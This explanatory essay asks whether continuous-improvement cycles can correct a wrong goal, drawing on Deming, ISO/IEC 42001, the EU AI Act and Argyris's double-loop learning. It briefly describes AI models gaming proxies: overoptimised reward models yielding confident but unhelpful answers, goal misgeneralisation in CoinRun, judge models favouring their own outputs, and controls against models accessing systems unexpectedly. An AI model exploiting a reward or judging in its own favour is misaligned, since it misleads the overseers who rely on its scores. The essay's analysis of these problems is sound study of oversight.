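# Can continuous improvement cycles correct a wrong goal? Evidence from organisations and from AI

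## Improvement cycles, AI objectives and two kinds of error

In an improvement cycle, an organisation repeatedly plans a change, makes it, measures the result and adjusts. Manufacturers adopted the method in the mid-twentieth century, and hospitals followed. ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI, now sets out the same method for AI developers. The method is appealing because each round can correct the last, so nobody has to get a product right at the first attempt. But each round aims at a target, and that target may itself be wrong. A goal failure occurs when an organisation meets its target, or comes close, but the people concerned still do not get what they want. AI is exposed to this because developers often cannot write down exactly what they want from a system, so they train it on a measurable substitute, called a proxy.

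### The cycle and its origin

The cycle is called either PDCA (plan, do, check, act) or PDSA (plan, do, study, act). Suppose the owner of a café wants shorter queues at lunch. The owner plans to add a second till and predicts that it will cut the average wait from six minutes to four (plan), then runs it for a week (do). The owner compares that week's average wait, four and a half minutes, with the prediction (check, or study) and uses the result to decide whether to keep the till, drop it or try something else (act). The next cycle starts from that decision.

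Walter Shewhart of Bell Laboratories published the first version of the improvement cycle in 1939. As Moen and Norman recount in *Circling Back* (2010), he took three steps of mass production (specification, production and inspection) and arranged them in a circle instead of a line. He compared them to the steps of science, with the specification as the hypothesis, production as the experiment and inspection as the test of the hypothesis. On that reading, the specification can be refuted like any other hypothesis.

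W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who had edited Shewhart's lectures, took a modified circle to Japan in 1950. Its steps were to design the product, make it, sell it, and then test it in service and through market research. The last step included finding out what users thought of the product and why other people had not bought it. *Foundation and History of the PDSA Cycle*, by Moen, gives a fuller wording that adds a line about redesigning the product in light of consumer reactions to quality and price. The question about non-buyers matters because a measure can improve while the business declines. In the café, the average wait also falls if the soup gets worse and customers stop coming, and only the customers who left can explain why they did.

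Japanese executives recast Deming's wheel as PDCA soon afterwards, though no individual ever claimed authorship. In their version, sales figures served as the check and complaints fed into the next plan. This captured less feedback than Deming's wheel, since people who never bought the product don't file complaints. But the quality engineer Kaoru Ishikawa later put the setting of goals and targets into the planning step, and wanted standards to change constantly in response to consumers.

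Deming still disliked PDCA, and in a 1990 letter he called it a "corruption". At a US government roundtable in 1980, he described his own circle as a plan for management and the Japanese one as something for a group that works on faults at the local level. The Deming Institute makes a similar distinction. Checking establishes whether the plan succeeded, while studying compares the result with a prediction and may overturn the theory behind it. What people learn can then lead them to "adjust the goal". These accounts come from Deming's admirers (Moen worked alongside him for years), but the act step in Deming's own 1993 diagram offers only three options: adopt the change, abandon it, or go through the cycle again. None of them concerns the goal. A widely used extension from 1994 does include the question "What are we trying to accomplish?", but places it before the cycle. So the choice between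 the two cycles doesn't settle whether a team will ever reconsider its goal, which depends on what the team measures and what its members may change.

### Where an AI system's objective sits

Unlike the café owner's target, which can be stated in one line, the objective of a large language model is spread over several layers, each a proxy for the one before.

The stated goal, at the top, is what an organisation says it is aiming at. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the specification as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it covers the behaviour the company wants and leaves out the training recipe. OpenAI usually writes it for a point up to three months ahead of what its models do, so part of the gap between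 text and behaviour is deliberate. The rest is unintended, because training can teach behaviour that contradicts the text, no training data covers every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, call their document the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, but also warn that Claude's behaviour may not match it. They concede that the stated goal itself may be mistaken, since some of their current thinking may come to look "deeply wrong in retrospect".

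Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the first technique to bring people's wishes into widely used chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method, which the researchers used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then compared different outputs for the same prompt and marked which they preferred. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the usual form, if two answers have scores s₁ and s₂, the predicted probability that a judge prefers answer 1 is 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)), which depends only on the difference between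 the scores. The last stage involved no human labelling. The language model generated answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with high scores.

RLHF can itself run as an improvement cycle. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a developer can collect new comparisons of the latest model's outputs, train a new reward model on them and repeat. Each round brings new data, but the judges and their instructions stay the same unless someone decides to change them.

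The operative goal steers training, and it can differ from the stated goal at every stage. Suppose the specification asks for honest expressions of doubt. A contractor working through many comparisons may prefer the answer that sounds sure of itself. The reward model then gives higher scores to confident answers, and perhaps to longer ones. Overoptimisation means training so hard against a proxy that its score rises while the quality it stands for falls. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a typical result is long, confident-sounding answers that score well but are no more helpful.

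The quantity that the algorithm maximises is usually not even the plain score. Lambert gives the common form, which in simplified notation is

R = s − λD

where s is the reward model's score, D measures how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of the model at the start of the stage, and λ sets the price of drifting. The penalty limits the damage a bad score can do, because it keeps the model near its starting point. It contains no information about whether s rewards the right thing. For current systems the operative goal has still more parts. Developers add rewards from automatic checks, for instance on whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, and from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model applies to each answer. Stated goals can also enter training more directly than they did in 2022. Anthropic has Claude models use the constitution to write training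 conversations and to rank possible responses, and then trains later models on the results.

Even a perfect reward does not guarantee the intended behaviour. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes misspecified rewards from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Its example is the video game CoinRun, where the agent was meant to collect a coin. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

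The last layer is the set of tests that a developer consults before a launch. If a company releases a model once it passes certain tests, those tests are also part of the operative goal. Lambert describes how laboratories pick a few tests and make repeated small changes to raise their scores. Some tests measure compliance with the stated goal directly. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of OpenAI's specification and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the answers for compliance. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe attribute part of the rise to changes in the specification after the older models were trained. GPT-5 Thinking may also have favoured its own answers, which Lambert notes models tend to do when they act as judges.

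One of their test cases shows that such a score can measure whether a model follows a rule, but not whether the rule is right. A developer has told the model to answer only ever with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The test records a success if the model gives one. That rule may be right, since businesses need the model to follow their instructions, but the user gets only a third of what they asked for. The test would also record a success if the model followed any other rule OpenAI might have written.

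### The thermostat and the two errors

A thermostat separates the two things that can go wrong. It compares a setting r with a reading y and acts on the difference:

e = r − y

A thermostat's control error, e, is the set temperature minus the room temperature. The heating comes on when e is positive and goes off when e reaches zero. If the occupants need 72°F but the thermostat is set to 68°F, a perfect controller brings the room to 68°F and holds it there. The control error is then zero, but the room is still 4°F colder than the occupants need.

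Write n for the temperature the occupants need. The shortfall they actually feel splits into two parts:

n − y = (n − r) + (r − y)

The first bracket is the goal error, here 72 − 68 = 4 degrees, and the second is the control error. Better equipment, more frequent readings and finer adjustments all shrink the control error but leave the goal error unchanged, because the controller's calculation doesn't use n. The organisational theorist Chris Argyris used the thermostat in much the same way, to distinguish single-loop learning (correcting the actions) from double-loop learning (also correcting the goals and assumptions behind them).

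Correcting a control error can even make the outcome worse. Suppose a sticky valve lets the room drift up to 71°F. The control error is now −3 degrees, which any competent engineer would treat as a fault, yet the occupants are only one degree short of what they need. The engineer repairs the valve and the room settles at 68°F, which eliminates the control error but leaves the occupants four degrees short again. When a target is bad enough, getting closer to it can move the result further from what people need. Evidence that a cycle raises performance against a target is therefore not even weak evidence that it finds bad targets.

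A faulty thermometer can cause the same problem. If it hangs next to a radiator, it may read 72°F while the room is at 68°F, and a correct setting does not help. Both a wrong setting and a faulty thermometer count as goal failures, because the system meets its target while the people in the room are cold. In AI training the two are hard to tell apart, because the instruction to the algorithm is in effect "make this score high".

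Contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 at the same size about 85% of the time. Most of these contractors came from the group whose preferences had trained the model, so the figure is strong evidence of a small control error but little evidence about the goal error. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The target is therefore unlikely to have been a quirk of one group of contractors, though people paid to judge isolated answers may not want what users need. Ouyang and colleagues describe the model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to "human values".

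### What it takes to notice a wrong setting

To discover that 68°F is the wrong target, people first need evidence that does not come from measuring against that target. A log of the control error does not help, however detailed, because the error is zero. Useful evidence includes occupants wearing coats at their desks, or, in Deming's case, interviews with people who did not buy the product.

A feedback signal can be independent of one part of a system but not another, and this limits which errors it can expose. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against only one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. The second reward model therefore exposed faults peculiar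 to the first, but it could not have exposed a fault in the human judgements, because both had learned from them. The same issue arises in Anthropic's consultation on its constitution, in which the company asked for comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. A model trained on an earlier constitution is less independent than the experts, because that constitution helped to shape its opinions.

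An outside signal can also become part of the reward. Lambert discusses using implicit feedback from users, such as asking for a new answer, closing the tab or writing an angry message. While a developer only monitors this feedback, it can be evidence that the reward is wrong. Once the developer trains on it, the optimiser will exploit it like the rest of the reward. This is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The developer then needs another outside signal.

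The second need is for someone to read the signal. A complaint in an unread inbox changes nothing, and neither does a survey that reaches only the people responsible for the boiler. The reader also has to be willing to treat the signal as evidence about the setting. Otherwise, when the controller shows zero error and the occupants say they are cold, the reader may conclude that the occupants are wrong.

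The third need is authority to change the setting. Many office thermostats sit behind a locked cover, and the caretaker who hears every complaint may not have the key. Deming's contrast between management and a group that works on local faults is partly about who has this authority. At OpenAI, any employee may comment on the specification or propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback and problems found in testing are among the things that usually prompt revisions. On paper, this process meets all three needs, at least for the specification. Changing the reward, the judges' instructions or the launch rule requires separate authority in each case.

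Authority to change a goal is also risky without outside evidence about whether the goal is right. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the specification, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the specification so that they match. Changing the specification may fix a bad rule, or it may weaken a good one to fit what the model already does. Either change removes the conflict, so only evidence from outside the specification and the model can show which has happened.

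## What AI management standards require to be reviewed

A management standard could require that someone look for evidence of a wrong goal and have the authority to act on it. The main international standard for AI is *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), published by the standards bodies ISO and IEC and usually known by its number, 42001. Companies adopt it voluntarily and can hire an outside body to certify that they conform. CEN, the European standards body, adopted the text unchanged in March 2026.

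The standard covers how a company manages its AI and leaves the company to decide what the AI is for. In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, Davies calls it "light on detail" and says it contains no guiding principles on the use of AI. Much of its wording is not specific to AI, because ISO and IEC use a common template for management standards. The template supplies the clause numbers and core text, and each committee inserts its own subject where the template has "XXX". The template's English text appears in *MSS のための調和させる構造 和文テンプレート* (2026), a bilingual edition from Japan's standards association (JSA). The core clauses on objectives, audits, reviews and corrective action are therefore much the same for an AI developer as for a paint factory.

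### Who sets the objective

Top management writes an AI policy (clause 5.2), which has to suit the organisation's purpose and provide a framework for setting AI objectives. The organisation then sets the objectives (clause 6.2), which must be consistent with the policy, measurable if practicable, monitored, and "updated as appropriate". No clause requires the organisation to test the purpose itself.

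The standard's clearest permission to change a goal is the phrase "updated as appropriate", which doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate or on what evidence. The standard's preference for measurable objectives also encourages companies to use proxies.

ISO/IEC defines an objective as a "result to be achieved", which may apply to a whole organisation or to a single product. It need not be what a model is trained to maximise. The edition listed in Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2024) has an annex of possible objectives, including fairness, privacy, safety and robustness. A company could adopt several of these and treat the reward used in training as a technical detail. Every review would then cover the company's stated goals, but might never examine the reward, even though it is the operative goal.

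The clauses that bear on goals do different jobs:

| Clause | What people do | What they compare against | Can this change the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 and 4.2, context and interested parties | The organisation decides whose needs it will address | No fixed yardstick | Yes, by changing what the objective must take into account |
| 5.2, AI policy | Top management sets the policy | The organisation's purpose | Yes, by changing the framework for objectives |
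| 6.2, AI objectives | The organisation sets and updates objectives | The policy and applicable requirements | Yes, "as appropriate" |
| 6.1.4 and 8.4, impact assessment | The organisation assesses consequences for people and societies | The effects on those people | Not by itself, though it supplies evidence |
| 9.2, internal audit | Auditors check the management system | The organisation's own requirements and the standard | No, but auditors report to managers |
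| 9.3, management review | Top management reviews the system at planned intervals | Its "continuing suitability, adequacy and effectiveness" | Yes |
| 10.1, continual improvement | The organisation improves the system | The same three qualities | Possibly, if "suitability" includes the goal |
| 10.2, corrective action | The organisation removes the causes of a fault | A requirement it failed to meet | Only if someone identifies the objective as a cause |

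### What counts as a fault

ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process for determining "the extent to which the audit criteria are fulfilled". For internal audits, the organisation chooses the criteria. An auditor can be independent of the team under audit and still have no say over the team's goals.

The definition of effectiveness has the same limit. Effectiveness is the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved", which corresponds to the control error in the thermostat example. Continual improvement means repeated activity to enhance performance, and performance means a "measurable result". Top management must review three qualities, but only suitability clearly allows them to ask whether the planned result was worth pursuing, and the standard doesn't define suitability.

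Corrective action begins with a nonconformity, which the standard defines as "non-fulfilment of a requirement". The organisation must then correct the fault, deal with its consequences, look for causes, check for similar faults elsewhere and review whether the fix worked. This procedure is thorough, but it starts only when someone has identified an unmet requirement, so an objective that harms people without breaching any requirement does not trigger it.

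Such an objective is harder to find than it seems, because the definition of a requirement is broad. It covers any need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", where "implied" means supported by custom or common practice. For example, a company cannot claim that a harm conforms if the law forbids it. A widely shared expectation that a product will not wear its users down might also count as a requirement.

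Clause 4.2 partly limits this breadth by letting the organisation determine which interested parties are relevant, what they require, and which of those requirements it will address through the management system. The organisation may also leave little record of how it chose. ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* (2023), a draft guide for people who write these standards, advises that the verb "determine" does not specifically require documented evidence. A company would breach clause 4.2 if it never considered its users' needs, but probably not if it considered a need and decided not to address it, unless the law required otherwise.

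### A recommender that maximises watch time

Suppose a video app's engineers train its recommender, the system that picks which video to offer next, to maximise watch time. The company's AI policy promises recommendations that viewers value. The company records an objective of raising average watch time from 40 to 44 minutes a day by December, and meets it in October.

The company also asks viewers in a survey how much of their viewing was worthwhile. When they watched 40 minutes a day, they considered 30 minutes worthwhile and regretted 10. Now that they watch 44, they consider 29 worthwhile and regret 15. The company has met its target, but its viewers get slightly less worthwhile viewing and regret 50% more time.

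In November, an internal auditor samples the records. The objective has an owner, a deadline and a measure, and an impact assessment is on file. The auditor finds that engineers launched two updates without the sign-off that company procedure requires, and records a nonconformity. The team traces the cause to a launch tool that lets people skip the form, and repairs the tool. A follow-up check shows no more missing forms. The work is competent and the paperwork is now complete, but the recommender still maximises watch time.

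A more searching auditor could go further and record a nonconformity against the objective itself, because objectives must be consistent with the AI policy, the policy promises value, and the survey suggests that the objective is reducing it. An audit can expose a wrong goal this way, but it depends on the wording of the policy. If the policy had promised "engaging" recommendations, the same objective would have conformed, and the auditor could have made much less use of the survey.

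The next opportunity is the management review, where the participants do have authority to change the objective. The standard requires them to consider earlier actions, changes in the company's circumstances and in the needs of interested parties, trends in performance (nonconformities, measurements and audit results), and opportunities for improvement. In this company's file, the one fault is closed, watch time is on target and the follow-up found no problems.

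The survey is part of the review only if someone includes it. Managers could count it as a measurement, but as Davies points out, organisations are free to decide what to monitor and measure. They could also count it as a change in viewers' needs, but if viewers have regretted a quarter of their viewing since the app launched, their needs may not have changed. The 2015 edition of ISO 9001, the quality management standard, has a more useful list of what to review because it explicitly includes customer satisfaction and feedback from interested parties.

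Even if executives see the survey, they don't have to replace watch time with a measure of worthwhile viewing. They can keep the target, add a reminder to take a break, and accept the remaining harm as a residual risk, which the standard allows if designated management approves. Either decision can conform to the standard, but executives will be tempted to keep the target if advertising revenue rises with watch time.

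### The reply from impact assessment

A defender of the standard could fairly object that this example leaves out the impact assessment clauses (6.1.4 and 8.4), which are the most likely to expose the problem. Impact assessment starts from people instead of targets. ISO/IEC defines it as a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing impacts on individuals, groups and societies. It must cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse. This recommender is intended to keep people watching, so an honest assessment would have to include the 15 minutes they regret.

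The separate risk assessment is less helpful. The company must align it with its AI objectives and identify risks that help or hinder achieving them. It must also consider consequences for individuals and societies, but only for the risks identified in this way. A harm that comes from achieving the objective fits awkwardly into this process, unless the company has also adopted an objective such as viewer safety. techUK describes impact assessment as finding foreseeable impacts, and risk assessment as concentrating on strategies for mitigation.

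The standard also defines interested parties broadly. They include anyone who perceives themselves to be affected by a decision, so viewers and their parents count without having to prove harm. The standard's reference controls cover ways for staff to report concerns and for people outside the company to report adverse impacts, and a company must justify leaving any control out.

ISO/IEC published more detailed guidance in May 2025, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005:2025). It has separate headings for people directly affected, for benefits and harms, and for measures to address them. A company that used it seriously would be much more likely to notice that its viewers regret watching.

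The reply correctly describes what the standard permits. A willing company can gather evidence about the people affected, put it before top management and change the objective. But it can also complete every step and keep the objective. The timing of assessments also makes a wrong goal harder to correct. *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, by the law firm CMS, lists three occasions for an assessment: design, deployment and significant changes in such things as use, data or law. A goal that was wrong from the beginning may involve no such change, so much depends on the assessment at the design stage, when there are no viewers to survey, and on whether anyone reconsiders the goal at the planned intervals.

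Evidence of how companies use these clauses is scarce. Companies must keep records of management reviews but need not publish them, and a certificate does not show whether a review ever replaced an objective. Much of the available material is the standards themselves and professional commentary on them, which can establish what a company is allowed to do but not how often it does it. A useful study would count how many impact assessments led a company to change an objective and how many led only to an extra safeguard.

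### The NIST framework and the EU AI Act

The US government's voluntary equivalent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), addresses purpose more directly. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. In the map function, an organisation describes what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it might affect, partly to help decide whether to build it at all. In the manage function, the organisation decides whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether development or deployment should go ahead. The framework also encourages feedback from people outside the development team. A team that followed it would have to consider not launching the recommender, although nobody enforces the framework and the team could decide to launch anyway.

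NIST is now updating the framework itself. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Companies could still examine topics removed from the voluntary framework, but they would have one less prompt to look for misinformation, a harm that a recommender trained on watch time might spread.

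The EU AI Act differs from both because it sets some of the criteria for assessing a system instead of leaving them all to the company. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a continuous risk management process, in which it identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. A system can therefore do what its provider wanted and still present a risk that the provider must address.

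Article 9 provides only a limited check on the goal, because the provider specifies the intended purpose and the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider also defines the test metrics and thresholds in advance. If watch time were the metric, the test would have the same weakness as the audit.

Article 17 requires a documented quality management system, which includes a strategy for complying with the Act and procedures for testing, monitoring and reporting incidents. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies. They must also use these data in their risk assessment. This improvement cycle has an external standard, though providers still do most of the measuring.

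Under Article 82, if a national authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests, it must require the operator to remove that risk. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent provision, because a certification body checks conformity and has no power over a harmful product that conforms. The authority can use Article 82 only if it learns of the risk, and the article doesn't require anyone to replace the system's objective if another measure removes the risk.

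None of these duties has been tested in practice yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A commercial video recommender is not normally on the list, so the company in the example would probably not be subject to them. If it ran a very large platform, a different EU law, the Digital Services Act, would require it to assess systemic risks from its recommender.

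### Auditors under the White House accord

In the United States, the newest commitments concern auditors and internal controls. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

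The accord contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies agreed on dates in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

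External auditors could improve on companies checking themselves, especially if they can examine systems that outsiders never see. Their criteria determine what they can discover about goals. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement describing controls that monitor the alignment of models in critical areas, to ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such access is a serious danger, and an auditor may well catch it. But the test is whether a model departs from what its developer expects, so an auditor applying it would have nothing to report about a recommender that maximised watch time exactly as its engineers intended.

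The board committee is better placed because directors can question a company's aims and press executives to change them, but its stated task is to review the company's compliance with the accord. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. This board could bring in judgement from outside the companies if its members may ask what a system is trained to achieve as well as whether its controls work.

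## Research on double-loop learning

Chris Argyris, who taught at Harvard, doubted that more auditing would lead companies to question their goals. Argyris (1982) argued in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, a reprint of a 1977 paper, that companies design quality control systems, and even the audits of those systems, for single-loop learning. For example, if a department misses its budget target, and managers can fix the cause without questioning the target or anyone's competence or loyalty, they will probably fix it. The error is much harder to find and correct if managers need to re-examine the target or if someone will get into trouble. Argyris and the philosopher Donald Schön spent more than two decades trying to explain why.

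### What counts as double-loop learning

Argyris and Schön began with individuals. *Chris Argyris*, a profile on the education website infed, describes the three parts of their 1974 model. Governing variables are the things a person tries to keep within an acceptable range, action strategies are what the person does to keep them there, and consequences are the results, intended or not. A café owner might want to keep the queue, the wage bill and the staff's goodwill within acceptable ranges, but opening a second till to shorten the queue might raise the wage bill. If the result is disappointing, single-loop learning means trying a different strategy, and double-loop learning means asking whether the governing variables are the right ones.

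People can also be wrong about their own goals. Argyris and Schön distinguished a person's espoused theory, which is the account they give of their actions, from their theory-in-use, which is the set of rules that govern those actions. Few people know their own theory-in-use, so a researcher has to infer it from what they do. The two terms correspond closely to an organisation's stated goal and its operative goal.

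Argyris and Schön's *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?* defines double-loop learning as learning that changes the values in the theory-in-use, as well as its strategies and assumptions. Under this definition, if a video company rewrites its AI policy to promise "valuable" recommendations but its engineers still train the recommender to maximise watch time, the company has done no double-loop learning.

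Their main example is a chemical company that wants to grow and sets up a research division to invent new technologies. The division succeeds, but many of its inventions don't fit the existing business. To sell them, the company would have to move from industrial materials to consumer products, with unfamiliar marketing and much shorter product cycles. This conflicts with the predictability that the managers also value, perhaps without ever having said so. Making the research division more efficient would worsen the conflict, because it would produce more inventions that the company could not use without becoming less predictable.

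Argyris and Schön do not count every way of settling this conflict as learning. If the chief executive sides with the researchers and overrules everyone else, the company's priorities may change, but nobody understands them any better. If managers find research projects that suit the existing business, they have found a single-loop solution. Double-loop learning requires them to examine the goals themselves, for example by asking why they adopted that growth target, who needs predictability, and how much of one they would give up for the other. They may then lower the goal rather than replace it, by closing the research division and expecting less growth.

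The chemical company's managers had a reason to re-examine their goals because two of those goals conflicted. Managers don't get this prompt when a company's goals all support each other, as watch time and advertising revenue do at the video company.

### Why people keep quiet about a bad goal

Argyris claimed that nearly everyone he studied followed the same theory-in-use in difficult situations, which he called Model I. Its governing values are to achieve one's own purpose, to win, to suppress negative feelings and to be rational. People acting on these values try to control the conversation, treat their own views as obviously correct, and avoid mentioning embarrassing facts. The governing values of the alternative, Model II, are valid information, free and informed choice, and commitment to decisions. People acting on these values share control, support their judgements with evidence that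 others can check, and discuss disagreements openly.

Suppose an engineer at the video company has read the viewer survey and suspects that watch time is a bad objective. Under Model I, the engineer might tell a manager that the survey "raises some interesting questions", to avoid criticising whoever chose the objective. The manager might reply that surveys are unreliable and move on to the next item. Both are polite, but they haven't tested whether watch time is a bad objective. Under Model II, the engineer would show the manager the figures, state their conclusion, and ask what evidence would show it to be wrong.

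Argyris called habits like the first conversation defensive routines. They protect people from embarrassment or threat, and so prevent them from finding out what causes it. His best-known example appears in *Double Loop Learning in Organizations*, a 1977 *Harvard Business Review* article. A multibillion-dollar corporation stopped making a product, which he called Product X, after losing more than $100 million on it. At least five employees had known six years earlier that it was a failure. Three were plant managers who dealt with the production problems every day. The other two worked in marketing, and realised that fixing those problems would make the product too expensive to compete.

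At first these employees hoped that hard work would save the product. When it didn't, they wrote memos to warn their superiors. They worded the memos carefully because top executives were praising Product X and disliked bad news that came without a solution. Middle managers, whose own studies had supported the product, found the memos too blunt and wanted time to check them. They then passed the bad news on gradually and cut the memos to short summaries. The executives underestimated the problem and kept praising the product. The employees who had warned them could not understand why, and wrote less often.

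The corporation had evidence that its goal was wrong and executives with the authority to change that goal, but the evidence did not reach them intact. This is a plausible explanation for the six-year delay. However, Argyris worked backwards from a known failure. To interpret the evidence at the time, the executives would also have needed to know how often plant managers are pessimistic about products that later succeed.

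Some of the difficulty comes from how information reaches senior managers, rather than from fear. They cannot follow every process, so they rely on numerical summaries that are easy to compare but leave out how people produced the results. Employees closer to the work know those details, but their knowledge is harder to compare or check. Argyris warned that tightening the reporting system could make matters worse, because staff may take it as a sign of distrust and withhold or falsify information. He mentioned recorded cases in which employees saw an information system producing errors and let them through while the costs mounted.

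According to Argyris, organisations do correct errors that people know about and can admit at little risk. They also correct threatening errors when hiding them would be even more threatening. This suggests that an outside authority can help by making it more dangerous to hide an error than to admit it, even if people inside the organisation become no more open. This approach works only for errors that someone has already noticed.

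### Two earlier theories of changing goals

Argyris and Schön borrowed their distinction from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who wanted to explain how a purely mechanical system could adapt to conditions its designer had not foreseen. *Design for a Brain* (first published in 1952) starts from an organism's essential variables, such as body temperature, which must stay within certain limits for the organism to survive. Ordinary feedback between the organism and its surroundings forms the first loop. If the resulting behaviour lets an essential variable move outside its limits, a second loop keeps changing the behaviour until the variable returns. Each change only has to be different from the last one, not better.

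Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate the idea. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position affected the other three through electric currents. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a switch moved to a new position and changed how that unit responded. Each switch had 25 positions, whose values Ashby took from a table of random numbers, so the machine had 390,625 possible combinations of settings. In one test he reversed a connection, so that the machine's corrections pushed a magnet further off centre. The first new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth brought the magnet back.

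Ashby compared this with an aircraft's autopilot. If an engineer connects an ordinary autopilot to the controls backwards, it makes every roll worse until the aircraft crashes. A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but would change its response once the roll became large enough.

The thermostat comparison leaves out a limitation of Ashby's homeostat, which could find new ways to keep a magnet within 45 degrees of the centre but could not discover that 45 degrees was the wrong limit. Similarly, a second loop could change a thermostat's setting until the occupants' body temperature was normal, but only because someone had already decided that body temperature was what mattered. The second loop corrects one goal by reference to another goal, which nothing in the machine corrects.

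Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, a university lecture on Ashby's work, also asks in what sense an essential variable is essential if it can go out of bounds without killing the organism. Ashby's partial answer was that the second loop must act before the variable reaches the point of no return. This requires a zone between normal and fatal values, and enough time in it for several failed attempts. An organisation that relies on trial and error to correct its goals needs a similar margin, and must also decide which of its variables are essential.

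A second theory came from Richard Cyert and James March, whose book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* appeared in 1963. They described firms that change their behaviour in response to short-run feedback, and change the rules behind that behaviour in response to longer-run feedback. The firms' targets also adapt to experience. As Luo and Shinkle (2024) explain, a firm in this theory sets its next target from its previous target, its own past performance and the past performance of comparable firms. In simple notation,

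G′ = aG + bP + cC

where G′ is the new target, G the old one, P the firm's performance, C the performance of comparable firms, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1.

This equation describes how a firm sets the level of its target once it has chosen what to measure. A video company could use it to raise its watch-time target from 44 minutes to 45 and then 46, adapting its goal each time without ever considering whether watch time was the right measure. Argyris and Schön had a deeper change in mind, but a company can record both kinds as "objective updated".

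### The quality of the evidence

Argyris worked as a researcher and a consultant at the same time. He observed meetings and asked managers to write up difficult conversations in two columns, one for what people had said and one for what the manager had thought but not said. This was a good way to study theories-in-use because it didn't rely on people's descriptions of their own principles. But Argyris or his close colleagues usually decided what the conversations showed, and *Chris Argyris* notes that they did the vast majority of the research on Models I and II.

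Argyris reported that every organisation he and Schön had studied so far matched his description of a system that inhibits learning. If that is right, the problem is very common. But it is also hard to show that Model I behaviour causes organisations to keep bad goals, because a researcher would need to compare these organisations with ones that behave differently, and Argyris had found none.

In one intervention, Argyris worked with a large newspaper whose top managers competed fiercely with each other. They believed that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve their problems. Argyris doubted it, but helped them get technical advice. A year later, some errors had disappeared, but the more difficult ones were now hidden inside the new financial system. The managers who had most opposed working on their rivalry admitted that the system had not reduced it.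 The case supports Argyris's view that better controls do not fix deeper problems, though it does not show that his own remedy would have worked.

There is less evidence for that remedy. The management writer Peter Senge described an Argyris workshop in which the whole group became far more alert within minutes, as people saw how their reasoning got them into trouble. But Argyris himself cited research in which people understood the new behaviour, accepted it and learned it well, but could not use it in everyday life. He ended his 1977 paper without recommendations because, as far as he knew, nobody had done the research needed to support them. In *Knowledge for Action* (1993), he reported more success with the directors of a consulting firm, whom he worked with for several years. That was only one firm, and directors who discuss problems more openly may still choose the wrong goals.

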